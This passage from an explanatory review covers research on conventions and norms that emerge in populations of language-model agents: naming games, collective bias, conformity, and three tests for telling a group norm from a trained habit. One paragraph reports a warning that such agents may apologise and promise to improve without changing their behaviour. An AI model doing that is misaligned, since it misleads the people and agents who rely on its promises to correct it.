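where m is that opinion's lead over its rival, from −1 to 1, and k is the strength of the majority's pull. Suppose 60% of agents favour one opinion, so m = 0.2. If k is 1.5, the next agent adopts it with a probability of 65%, and the majority tends to grow. If k is 0.8, the probability is 58%, and the majority tends to shrink. Consensus requires a k above 1. In some models k falls below 1 in large groups, apparently because they can't pick out a slim majority in a long list of opinions.

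### Conventions that emerge between models

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the majority's answers or started from existing opinions. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, let agents produce a convention themselves. In each round, randomly paired agents from a population of 24 each chose a name from a list of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions and didn't know that it belonged to a population.

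In three of the four models, the whole population was using one name by about round 15, with each agent playing about twice per round. Populations of 200 also reached agreement. But populations settled on some names much more often than others, even in models that showed no preference in an agent's first choice.

A version with only two names, Q and M, shows how this happened. Llama 3.1 agents initially chose M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from half. After a match they almost always repeated the name, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. But after two mismatches in a row, they favored M. An agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56% of the time overall, and further matches reinforced that lead. Testing a single agent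 with no memory of earlier interactions would not have revealed the bias.

Agents that always used the other name could overturn an established convention. The share of the population needed ranged from 2% in one model to 67% in another, and also depended on which name was established. In Llama 3.1, the population abandoned the weaker name even without such agents.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) extended this to larger populations by simulating agents with choice probabilities taken from real models. Interaction sometimes led populations to agree on the word a single agent would usually avoid. As populations grew, they settled on the same word more often, until every population that reached agreement chose it. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000. Given a choice between "her"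 and "his", Qwen and Phi populations leaned towards "her", and GPT-4o and Llama populations towards "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

### Three tests for a norm

When agents behave alike, the group may have produced the behaviour, or each agent may have brought it along. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose three tests to tell these apart:

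1. **Regularity.** Does behaviour in the group become more alike?
2. **Social maintenance.** Agents must be able to affect something that other agents act as if they care about, such as a score or acceptance. If the researchers remove this ability, does the shared behaviour disappear? (A behaviour that persists still counts if the same group maintained it earlier, as with an internalised norm.)
3. **Multiple equilibria.** If similar groups start again under similar conditions, do they sometimes settle on different behaviour?

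When animals all drink at the only pond in a dry landscape, their behavior passes the regularity test but fails the test of social maintenance. Trading firms' race for the fastest connection passes both, since each firm invests only because its rivals do. But the race fails the test of multiple equilibria, because every such market ends up as fast as technology allows. The convention of driving on the left or the right passes all three tests.

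The first three rows below follow Anagnou and Salge, and the other two apply their tests to further cases.

| Shared behaviour | Regularity | Social maintenance | Multiple equilibria | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model adopts a scripted majority's answer | Yes | No, because scripted peers can't react | Not applicable | Training |
| 24 agents agree on a name | Yes | Yes, through the score | Yes, but some names win more often | The group, with a bias from the model |
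| A very large population agrees on a word | Yes | Yes, through the score | No, the same word always wins | Training, amplified by interaction |
| Survey personas become traditional and survival-oriented | Yes | Untested, but most of the departure came before much interaction | All three models shifted the same way | Training or the choice of topics |
| Agents with CRSEC's store of personal norms stop smoking in a café | Yes | Plausibly, through objections | Same result in all five runs | Training or the norm entrepreneurs |

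Anagnou and Salge call conformity to a scripted majority an *emulated regularity*. People have reasons to agree with a group, because others can exclude or mock them if they don't, and they often write about this. A model trained on their text acts as if agreement mattered, even when nobody is there to react. Further training to follow instructions reduced this conformity, sharply in some models, so the tendency probably comes from the initial training text.

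Passing all three tests doesn't show that agents had values of their own. In the naming game, the researchers supplied the goal by awarding points. Anagnou and Salge therefore recommend also running experiments without explicit payoffs, to see what models treat as important without being told what matters.

The test of multiple equilibria may be too strict. Almost every human society prohibits killing its own members without good reason, and would probably do so again if history restarted. That prohibition would fail the test, yet people enforce it and feel bound by it. Failing the test is therefore better evidence that a group's rule isn't arbitrary than that the group has no norm.

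Complaints are also weak evidence of social maintenance. When the token-trading posts flooded Moltbook, agents in other forums wrote 886 posts about them, 305 of which were complaints. These complaints resemble sanctioning, but to count as social maintenance they would have to change what the offenders did. Anagnou and Salge warn that language-model agents may apologise and promise to improve without changing their behaviour.

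### Shared priors and empty labels

A newcomer that infers norms from language-model agents can easily overestimate the strength of its evidence. Suppose it asks five agents whether a park's regulars mind litter, and all five say yes. If the answers were independent and each multiplied the odds by 4, the five together would multiply the odds by 1,024. But if the agents are copies of one model that would say yes about any park, their answers leave the odds unchanged. Asking different models helps only to the extent that their training differs. NormGym's arbitrary norms avoid this problem.

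Diversity in agents' descriptions can be just as misleading, because agents described differently may still act alike. A designer might fill a simulated park with 50 agents described as hating litter and 50 described as indifferent to it, then watch them agree within a day. If the agents described as indifferent never acted that way, there was no conflict to resolve, even though the agreement would look like persuasion or the internalisation of a norm.

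The designer can check this by running each agent alone, with its own description and then with the opposite one. If the agent drops its wrapper just as often either way, the description hasn't given it a personal norm about litter. If its behaviour changes, the designer can test it again after its time in the group, with its memory of the group erased. If it then returns to how it behaved alone, it was relying on the remembered interactions and still had its assigned norm to weigh against the group's.
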